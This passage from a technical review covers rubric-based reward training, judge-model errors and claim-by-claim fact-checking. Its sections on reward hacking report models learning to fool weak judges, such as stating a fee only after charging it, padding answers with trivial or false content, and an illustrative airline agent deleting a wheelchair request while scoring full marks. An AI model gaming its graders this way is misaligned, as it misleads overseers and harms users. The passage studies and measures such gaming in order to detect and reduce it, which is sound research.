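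Rubrics look better for judge models. Nagl describes a test by Cope and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four American law exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a short prompt. Asking for a separate score on each part of the rubric added nothing. Similarly, Gunjal and colleagues found that a single rating based on the whole rubric beat a weighted sum of separate rulings. In both cases the benefit came from telling the judge what to look for. Separate rulings may still be worth having if someone needs to check them.

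### Whether criteria can be fixed in advance

The education researcher Royce Sadler raised the main objection to rubrics in 2009, well before language models could apply them. Sadler contrasts the analytic method, which fixes the criteria before anyone reads the work, with a holistic method in which the assessor judges the whole first and then explains the judgment. The argument against the analytic method goes roughly like this:

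1. Any list is a selection from a much larger set of qualities that could matter, and which ones do matter depends on the piece of work.
2. Some work will therefore score well on every listed criterion and still be mediocre, while some brilliant work will score modestly.
3. Experienced assessors notice these cases and usually trust their overall impression. They must therefore be using a standard that the list does not capture.
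4. They should make the overall judgment first and then name the criteria that mattered for this piece of work.

Ruth Adler's wheelchair request illustrates the first step. Nobody thought to put it in the airline's rubric, but a good clerk reviewing the changed booking would have noticed that the request was missing.

The usual defense of rubrics is that overall impressions vary too much to be fair. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script without a point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. Graders also give better marks for length and legible handwriting. In another German mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points without a grading scheme and 2.94 with one. Even with a rubric, graders still interpret the same criterion differently. Greater consistency also doesn't answer Sadler's objection,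 because graders using a list that leaves out something important will all make the same mistake.

Stated criteria also make a grade easier to challenge. A student can point to a criterion and the passage that meets it, and ask whether other students got the point for similar work. Sadler's method also gives the student reasons, but the assessor chooses them after reaching the verdict, so it is harder to tell whether the same standard applied to everyone. German examination law takes a middle position. Examiners must apply their standards equally and give the main reasons for a grade, but they may depart from a point scheme and must not mark a defensible solution wrong because it differs from the expected one.

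Sadler's argument assumes that the assessor can recognize quality without a list of criteria, which is plausible for a lawyer with 20 years of practice but much less so for a judge model. In one of the studies that Nagl reviews, models graded German criminal law answers without a rubric or sample solution, and their grades barely correlated with human grades. A rubric gives such a model expertise it lacks, but it can keep an expert from using knowledge that the rubric's author didn't write down.

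Nagl suggests, as a compromise, reserving up to a tenth of the points for overall quality, which the grader may award only with a written reason. A grader could then take the missing wheelchair request into account. But the agent that deleted the request had scored 10 out of 10 on the airline's rubric, so it would still score 9 and pass.

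## Training a model against a rubric

Suppose Ruth Adler's airline uses its rubric as the reward for training the agent. The average score rises from 7 to 9.5, but complaints also increase. One possible cause is *judge failure*, in which the judge model credits criteria the agent did not meet. For example, the agent may have learned to charge the customer first and then write "as discussed, the change costs $120", which the judge accepts as stating the cost beforehand. Another possible cause is *rubric omission*, in which the judge rules correctly on every criterion but the rubric leaves out something that matters, such as the wheelchair request. In both cases, the airline sees a rising score and worse service. A better judge model would fix judge failure, but even a perfect judge would pass an agent that deletes wheelchair requests, because no criterion covers them.

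### One judge for training and three for checking

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed a study to tell these faults apart. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own automatically written rubric. In each field they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. The reward was the usual weighted sum of the judge's rulings.

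A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. Any difference between the panel's score and the training judge's score therefore comes from the judges, not the rubric. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of rulings in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, and most of its errors were false accepts.

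The main measure is the *exploitation rate*, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions. For criterion k of question i, let w be its weight. Let N be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and let J be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise N and J are 0. Then:

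exploitation rate = Σ wᵢₖNᵢₖJᵢₖ / Σ wᵢₖNᵢₖ

If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 3, the rate is 30 percent (3 of the 10 points). The rate would be 0 if even one panel member accepted that criterion.

With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the trained model had the same problem. In medicine with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

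A rising exploitation rate alone doesn't prove that the model is learning to fool the judge. Once a model stops improving, it earns few new credits honestly, so the judge's random errors account for a larger share of the new credits. But random errors would remove as many credits as they added, so they would not explain why GPT-4o-mini's score for the model kept rising until the end or nearly the end of training. The panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, which has physician-written criteria and a different judge, the score of the model trained with the weak judge also peaked and then fell, from 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

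"Strong" here means reliable at applying a rubric, which doesn't necessarily require a bigger model. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three training judges. The one with 32 billion parameters produced about as good a model as the other two, a 235-billion-parameter model and a leading commercial model.

### How undeserved credit arises

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They had GPT-5.4 explain each error in one sentence and then sorted the explanations. One of their criteria requires an answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. These invented answers to that question show the recurring errors:

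- Compound criteria partly met (36.0 percent of cases): the answer explains that plasma grows more than red cells but doesn't mention the dilution, and the judge gives full credit.
- Unstated content credited (34.6 percent): the answer says only that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge infers that the writer had dilution in mind.
- Loose matching (29.4 percent): the answer says that the blood changes in many ways during pregnancy, and the judge accepts it because the topic is right.

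GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests the errors are shared by model judges. A rubric writer could avoid some of them by splitting compound criteria, but then a response can earn points for one half without the other.

### Knowing when to stop

Running a panel of expensive models throughout training costs too much for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. During training the model sees only the question. For this measurement, the researchers also show it the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and compute how probable the model finds each answer with and without the rubric in view. If ℓ_with and ℓ_without are the average log-probabilities per token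 (a word or part of a word), the gap is:

Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

The gap is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric in view are less likely without it. If an answer has an average log-probability of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards 0 as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, both peaked in the middle of training, while the training reward gave no reason to stop. Across the three model sizes in medicine, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with up to 1.81 points for stopping when the training reward peaked.

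The method works because models do well when they can see the rubric. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in view, higher than any trained version scored without it. But this reliance on the rubric means the gap can't reveal what the rubric omits. If an airline agent's rubric doesn't mention wheelchairs, the agent can behave exactly as if it could see the rubric and still ignore them.

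### Higher scores and worse answers

To look for rubric omission, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The three panel members judged each pair of answers, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The same models gave both verdicts, so the reversal doesn't come from a difference in the judges' ability. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

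| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. In a medical coding example from *Recursive Reward Improvement via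 Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an answer lists an external cause code as the principal diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid, yet it meets all four criteria because the rubric requires only that the code appear.

The 78.4 percent probably overstates the loss, because judges working without the rubric were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which closely describes the difference between the two models. The loss was also smaller on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5 percent of the weight and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

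Other studies found that rubric training improved answers. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a human annotator compared answers to 100 science questions without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the rubric-trained model on 72 and the untrained one on 6. However, the annotator saw the titles of the rubric's criteria, so may have favoured the qualities the rubric lists. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two judge models that saw a reference answer but no rubric. Their average rating of the answers rose slightly after training, from 0.743 to 0.755.

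The results of training against a rubric seem to depend heavily on the field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judge models that were not given a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but nearly always preferred the trained one in creative and other writing.

### The panel's own errors

Both of Mahmoud's results depend on models judging other models. To test the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared about 3,200 of its rulings per field with those of medical and science experts. The panel members' macro F1 scores against the experts were between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. Counting only the panel's unanimous rejections did not improve agreement with the experts.

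The exploitation rate of 15 to 28 percent under the strong judge therefore mixes the judge's errors with the panel's, in unknown proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they require the panel to be unanimous. That follows only if the panel rarely rejects a criterion unanimously but wrongly, which the comparison with experts doesn't establish.

The rise under the weak judge is stronger evidence, because a constant bias in the panel would shift the whole curve without making it rise. A bias that grows during training could still cause a rise. For example, all three panel members might overlook the same buried fact as the answers get longer. The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so their rulings can't show whether this happened.

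Judges' verdicts are even less reliable without a rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model's science answers in 1 percent of decided comparisons, and the other preferred them in 90 percent.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoid the problem by choosing a task with an exact answer. Their model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked an action, given ten features such as the tool and the user's role. The features have 124,416 combinations, so a program can work out exactly which ones a decision depended on. They trained the model with various flawed checkers while that program scored every answer.

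One flawed checker tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but ignored irrelevant extras. When a model was trained against it, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one answer from late in training, the model cited eight features where three would have been enough. The amount of damage varied between repetitions, but all ten that used this checker showed some. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average, and using a judge model as the reward did no harm in this task. This is good evidence that a checker can make a model worse if it rewards including relevant features but ignores irrelevant ones.

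### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts most of the blame on the weighted sum, which lets minor points outweigh a vital one, rather than on omissions from the rubrics. It uses two measures from HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, and *appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Ordinary rubric training of the model Qwen3-4B raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

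The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they only reworded an answer.

Their remedy, ProRubric, changes how the criteria combine:

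1. Before training, a model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups. In medicine these follow the phases of care, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go.
2. The model rewrites each group as one description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care.
3. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group. A group earns the combined weight of its criteria only if all of them hold and the failure clause does not apply.

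In the earlier chest pain example, answer A left out the ambulance but beat answer B by 12 points to 11 because it met all six minor criteria. Suppose a rubric writer groups the ambulance (5 points) with the two minor criteria about what to do until it arrives (2 points each), and puts the other four minor criteria in a second group. Answer A now earns only the second group's 8 points. Answer B earns the first group's 9 points if the three minor criteria it met include both of the ones about waiting. Otherwise it earns nothing.

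ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. To find out why, the researchers also tested one change at a time to ordinary rubric training. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave an appropriateness of 34.9, and a single overall rating for the whole checklist gave 36.7. Making answers 42 percent shorter gave only 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria while reducing that of trivial ones gave 25.3. So how the criteria combine matters, and the overall rating did about as well as ProRubric on appropriateness without any regrouping.

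However, ProRubric still scores 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The paper attributes this gap to the points a model can add up across groups. But when the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, which left nothing to add up, appropriateness was still only 36.9. The learning signal was weaker in that experiment because sampled answers to the same question often got identical rewards. Even so, rubric omission looks like a better explanation for much of the gap, as Mahmoud and colleagues would expect.

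Grouping also makes judging harder because each group is a compound criterion. In Mahmoud's study, undeserved credit most often went to responses that met only part of a compound criterion. With a weak judge, ProRubric might therefore correct one fault but give more undeserved credit.

The best medical result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came from using a rubric to select training examples instead of as a reward. The model learned to imitate published answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts under the rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about as good as ProRubric's, but its score on a hard multiple-choice science test fell from 41.1 to 36.0. Picking the best of six answers with a rubric seems to do far less harm than training against a rubric for hundreds of steps.

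### Rubrics that change during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some of a question's criteria at each training step, typically 30 to 50 percent, and computes the reward from the rest. A model that has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized" is then rewarded for this only some of the time. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The method removes the same criteria for all 16 because answers scored on different criteria would not be comparable.

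The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the model on separate tests with their own rubrics. Late in training, dropout that removed half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The peak medical score was nearly the same with and without dropout (31.5 and 31.2). Dropout mainly slowed the later decline, so a developer who could recognize the peak and stop there would have done about as well without it. Even with dropout, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 37.2 percent of the medical criteria, as judged by Claude, down from 40.4 percent. Removing 60 percent of the criteria did worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

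Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the requirement is dropped half the time. It beat ordinary dropout in both fields at all three model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

But nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues ran only one setting twice, a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Block Dropout's 2.8-point advantage is measured against the lower of the two ordinary-dropout scores. Gains of two or three points could be luck, though the 7-point gain in science is less likely to be.

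Other researchers replace criteria as the model improves. A criterion that every sampled answer fully meets adds the same amount to every score, so the model learns nothing from it. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to replace only these criteria, basing the new ones on differences between the current answers. For writing video scripts, the average score on a fixed set of 12 measures was 72.0 out of 100 with unchanging rubrics, 75.8 when the new criteria targeted flaws and 74.0 when they targeted desirable qualities. This fits the evidence that rubrics contain too little about what to avoid. GPT-5.4 also gave the final scores, which may have favored the new method, but people who compared the scripts blind also preferred the new method's.

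Renewing a rubric can also make it worse. Tian and colleagues adapted two other renewal methods to the same task, and both scored below the corresponding fixed rubrics. One came from *DR Tulu* (2025), where it had worked well for research reports. When the DR Tulu model began putting irrelevant Python code in its answers, the method added criteria penalizing this, and it became rarer. The adapted method may have discarded criteria that were still useful for scripts. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs a rubric's defects before training starts, and developers could combine this repair with any of these methods.

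### Exact checks for single criteria

A program can help check some rubric criteria in place of a judge model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. Many of the criteria have a known correct value, such as the time on a clock. For these, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge model handles the remaining criteria, which make up about 39 percent of those in their test data. If an answer fails any essential criterion, its reward is 0.

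The extractor never sees the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting the one in the answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image, because they might solve the problem themselves and credit the answer with their own solution.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. When a judge model judged every criterion, it wrongly credited 21.2 percent of criteria for answers designed to trick it and 15.1 percent for answers that never reached a conclusion. Using exact checks where possible lowered these rates to 18.0 and 11.5 percent, and accuracy on ordinary answers stayed at about 95 percent.

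The gain is modest because the exact comparison relies on an inexact extraction step. On the trick answers, criteria with an exact check had a higher false-accept rate (21.4 percent) than criteria left to the judge (13.7 percent).

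## Checking a text claim by claim

Yu and colleagues could check a value in an answer because somebody had already written down the correct one. A biography or research summary may contain dozens of facts with no such answer key. *Claim decomposition* splits the text into short statements that a checker can look up one by one in a source such as Wikipedia. Unlike a rubric's criteria, which exist before the answer does, these statements come from the answer itself, so the checks can cover only what it contains.

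### One paragraph, six steps

Suppose Ruth Adler asks a chatbot whether an invented airline, Northway Air, is reliable. It answers:

> Northway Air opened a hub in Denver in 2024. It cancelled 1 percent of its flights there last summer, not counting those cancelled for bad weather. Complaints fell by a third because the airline had hired more staff. You'll love flying with Northway.

A typical checker works like this:

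1. A language model splits the text into single claims, such as "Complaints fell by a third".
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, which researchers call *decontextualisation*. "It cancelled 1 percent of its flights there" becomes "Northway Air cancelled 1 percent of its Denver flights last summer". Without this step "it" has no referent, and a search could return the cancellations of any airline.
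3. The model drops whatever nobody can check, here the last sentence.
4. A program searches for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. A judge model reads each claim with its evidence and rules whether the evidence supports it.
6. A program combines the rulings. It can report the share of supported claims, or pass the text only if every claim is supported.

The order of the steps varies. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, first find the checkable content, then rewrite it, note relations such as cause and time, and finally split it.

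Suppose the airline cancelled 1 percent of its flights for reasons other than weather and 4 percent in total. Complaints did fall by a third and the airline did hire more staff, but complaints fell because it had closed its complaints phone line. A careless split could give these rulings:

| Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Northway Air opened a hub in Denver | Supported |
| Northway Air's Denver hub opened in 2024 | Supported |
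| Northway Air cancelled 1 percent of its Denver flights last summer | Not supported |
| Complaints about Northway Air fell by a third | Supported |
| Northway Air hired more staff | Supported |

The text scores 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. The cancellation claim lost its qualifier about the weather, so the checker rejects a sentence that was true. The sentence about complaints was false, but the split turned it into two true claims, neither of which includes a cause. A careful split would keep the qualifier and add a claim that the hiring caused the fall, which would raise the score to 5 out of 6, or 83 percent. The false reject and the false accept almost cancel out, so someone who looks only at the score would not notice them.

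### FActScore and SAFE

The approach became popular through Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked language models for biographies and measured how many of the facts Wikipedia supported. If A is the list of single facts in a response y, and C is the source, then:

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions.

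In the original study, people checked biographies of 183 subjects, for about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71 percent. Accuracy was lower for obscure people and towards the end of each biography. The researchers also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that were marked unsupported. Five were opinions, often copied from Wikipedia, and three were marked unsupported by mistake.

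An automated version came within 2 percentage points of the human score, provided the researchers chose the right variant for each model. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging single facts but sometimes worse at estimating the overall score. Most of ChatGPT's errors were accepting claims it should have rejected, which inflated the score, while the smaller model's errors went both ways and largely cancelled out.

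The formula measures *precision*, the share of stated facts that are right, but not *recall*, the share of the relevant facts that the text includes. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. It says that she was queen, that her father's annulment cost her a place in the succession, and that her half-brother became king, but it never explains how she got back into the succession and became queen. The biography still scores well because nearly everything in it is accurate. A model can also raise its score by declining to write about people it knows little about, because the average leaves out prompts the model doesn't answer.

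SAFE, published in 2024 by Jerry Wei and colleagues, uses Google searches instead of Wikipedia and adds a step that resolves pronouns. It also sets a target number of facts, K. If S facts are supported, recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to be more factual, uses F1@100 as its main measure. There, a response with 20 facts, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. A response with 90 supported facts out of 100 scores 0.9, though FActScore would rank it below the first response.

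But this kind of recall counts every fact equally, so naming Mary's tutors would raise it as much as explaining how she became queen.

### Methods in 2026

Newer methods mostly fix particular steps or assumptions. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) deals with lost qualifiers. One example is the statement that, as of 2026, France has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments. If a splitter reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the claim may be wrong. If it keeps everything in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim count as false. TriQua stores the core fact with the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. Each part counts as one unit, so a wrong year alone would give a score of 2/3. Qualifiers can also state a cause, so the method could in principle preserve the false "because" in the Northway text.

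On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.91 with scores based on human rulings. Two older methods mostly did nearly as well. However, the human scores come from rulings on single facts without qualifiers, so they are a poor test of whether a method keeps context.

The assumption that all facts matter equally fits medicine poorly. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) has a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much harm each claim in a veterinary answer could do if it were wrong. The claim's weight is this rating raised to the power 2.426, so a drug dose rated 5 weighs about 50 times as much as a study's publication date rated 1. If an answer contains only these two claims and the dose is unsupported, it scores about 2 percent, compared with 50 percent under FActScore.

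The weights depend on judgment, and the veterinary experts who rated the same claims agreed only moderately. For scores expressed as a share, a version without harm ratings matched the experts' weighted scores about as well as one with them. The ratings helped mainly when the researchers measured total unsupported risk.

Magomere and colleagues trained a small model to split texts into claims, rewarding it for correct formatting, accurate final verdicts and meeting a checklist for good claims. Its macro F1 averaged 71.8 percent over six tests, compared with 65.5 for FActScore's splitting prompt and 71.1 for a much larger model with the researchers' own prompt. The small model produced about 8 claims per text, while the FActScore prompt produced 23, including trivial ones such as a statement that a certain date is a date. These are nearly always true, so they inflate the share of supported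 claims.

When Magomere and colleagues left out the checklist and trained only on formatting and verdict accuracy, the model learned to split texts less. This improved its results on texts like those it had trained on. On a different set of ChatGPT answers, its macro F1 fell from 68.6 percent before training to 58.9 or 64.9 percent, depending on the form of the reward. With the full reward it reached 67.2 percent, still slightly below the untrained model.

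### Does splitting help?

The argument for splitting a claim into parts is that a checker can miss a false detail among true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that when evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts a third, a model that judges the claim as a whole may accept it. Judging each part separately exposes the contradiction.

The evidence on whether splitting claims improves checking is mixed. For claims containing numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised macro F1 by 31.6 percent, while *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it made verdicts worse because some of the sub-questions drifted away from the central fact. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models, but cost two to four times as much. Hu, Long and Wang (2025) tried to explain such conflicts in *Decomposition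 Dilemmas*. According to Liu and colleagues, that study found that splitting can hurt the checking of short claims when the judge is strong, because errors made while extracting the claims carry over into the final verdict.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested two further explanations. One is that each sub-claim needs evidence about that sub-claim, and the other is that the rulings on the sub-claims have to be reliable. The researchers took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news, along with news articles from the same days. Three annotators ruled on the 1,169 sub-claims and marked the sentences that justified each ruling. A language model then judged whether each whole rumour was true, with different kinds of help:

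| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with human rulings, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with human rulings, matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with matching evidence but no rulings | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with a model's rulings, matching evidence for each | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with a model's rulings, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

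Splitting clearly helped only when the model had both matching evidence and human rulings. The last row is closest to what a real system would have, and its score is far below the result without splitting. The model-ruling rows come from a smaller test set, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little, but a 13-point drop is probably too large to be chance. The study used only one model, with 14 billion parameters, to judge whole claims, and a stronger one might handle repeated evidence better.

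The kind of error in the rulings may also matter. A second model ruled "unverified" on 35 percent of sub-claims, compared with 16 percent for the language model, and was much less accurate overall. With matching evidence, its rulings were still almost as useful for judging the whole claim (0.584 against 0.596). Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining does less damage than a confident mistake. This is plausible, but the 0.584 varied a lot between runs.

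These findings explain much of the disagreement. Some tests supply the right evidence with each claim, so a strong judge gains little from splitting and can lose context. In one such test, Liu and colleagues found that direct checking beat all three splitting methods overall, though their own method came within 0.3 points of it with one model and 4 points with another. Splitting may help more with long answers that come without evidence, because a search for one claim may find evidence that a search for the whole answer would miss. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that scoring single claims usually detected errors in long answers better than scoring whole sentences. They measured whether the same model's other answers to the question agreed, without using outside sources.

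The rule for combining the verdicts on individual claims also affects the result. If one rejected claim is enough to reject the whole text, each added claim is another chance to reject it wrongly. On long chatbot answers, Magomere and colleagues compared their splitter with a method that hardly splits. That method passed 94 percent of the good answers but caught only 8 percent of the bad ones, while their splitter passed 61 percent and caught 50 percent. Neither was much better than guessing, and which is preferable depends on whether false accepts or false rejects are worse.

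### Errors in the split

Kartáč and colleagues checked 120 passages that a model had split into claims and found problems, mostly minor, in 11 of them. Five claims had changed slightly in meaning and two still contained an unresolved reference, but no claims were missing or invented. Correcting the faulty splits barely changed the average score.

Earlier audits were less reassuring. *WiCE* (2023) examined errors in 30 examples and found missing intermediate clauses in 16.7 percent and excessive splitting in 13.3 percent. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) split the same biographies with several methods and got different FActScores. With one method, the original text supported only 86 percent of the claims. The paper recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, which removes invented claims but can't restore anything the splitter left out.

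Part of the explanation is probably that splitters have improved. The veterinary passages were also short, usually about one sentence, and the model could read the preceding text while splitting them. The audits also measured different things. Many test whether each claim follows from the original sentence. "Complaints about Northway Air fell by a third" passes that test even though the causal link has been lost. Only a test of the claims as a set can detect such omissions.

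The model that splits a text into claims can also hide an error by correcting it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a text that gives a false date of birth for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter writes the correct date instead, the checker finds support for it and the false text gets a high score. Yu and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by hiding the correct value from their extractor. A splitter is harder to protect, because a language model may have already learned the right date.

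### Scoring against the full claim

A checker can recover some lost context by returning to the original claim after examining its parts. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, first break a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and extract evidence for each. A model then checks whether the evidence supports the full claim and changes the verdict if necessary. For the sentence about complaints, the model would check whether any evidence shows that hiring caused the fall, and should reject the claim if none does.

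Breaking claims down into a fixed list of questions lowered accuracy considerably without the extra step of scoring against the full claim. On FEVER, a test with mostly short claims about facts in Wikipedia, the breakdown cut one model's accuracy from 88.7 to 61.1 percent, and the extra step raised it to 78.7 percent. Across the ten comparisons in which the breakdown had reduced accuracy, the extra step recovered 53 percent of the loss. The fixed list of questions caused much of the loss, since splitting the claims into single facts instead gave 93.3 percent for the same model, better than not splitting at all.

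The researchers also measured how often the evidence cited for a "supported" verdict supported the claim. On one set of news claims, a model that judged claims directly was right 67 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of its "supported" verdicts cited adequate evidence. Breaking claims down and adding the extra step lowered accuracy to 54 percent and raised the share with adequate evidence to 68 percent. The lower accuracy might be acceptable to someone who wants to inspect the reasons for a verdict, but not to someone who only needs the verdict.

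### Six true claims

Suppose the chatbot gives Ruth a different answer:

> Northway Air's cabin crews have won two awards. Its planes are four years old on average, and its seats are wider than most. Last summer it cancelled 1 percent of its Denver flights, not counting those cancelled for bad weather. It appointed a new head of maintenance last year. One of its planes lost an engine over Kansas.

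All six claims are true, and a perfect checker would score the answer at 100 percent. But Ruth will probably underestimate her risk of being stranded, because the answer omits the total cancellation rate of 4 percent. The emphasis is also misleading, since she asked about reliability and half of the claims are about awards, new planes and wide seats. The airline appointed the new head of maintenance in response to the engine failure, but the order of the claims suggests that the new head was already in charge when the engine failed.

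FActScore can't detect any of this because it averages over the stated facts. An omitted fact doesn't count, all stated facts have the same weight, and reversing the last two sentences doesn't change the score. Min and colleagues warn that the metric may not suit texts that deceive deliberately or by implication.

Scoring against the full claim doesn't solve the problem either, because the sentence about cancellations is true as a whole. Dey and Collomosse use the term "undercutter" for evidence that seems to support a claim until the missing context is added. They say their method does not solve such cases and leave them to separate research on half-truths. Harm ratings would give the engine failure more weight than the seats, but they apply only to claims in the text, and Kartáč and colleagues say their score doesn't address omissions.

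Other proposals use information from outside the text. One compares the text with a list of reference facts it should contain, an approach that Liu and colleagues attribute to the 2025 method VeriFact. For Ruth's question, the list would need to include the total cancellation rate. The list works like a rubric for completeness, so it helps only if whoever writes it thinks of the right fact.

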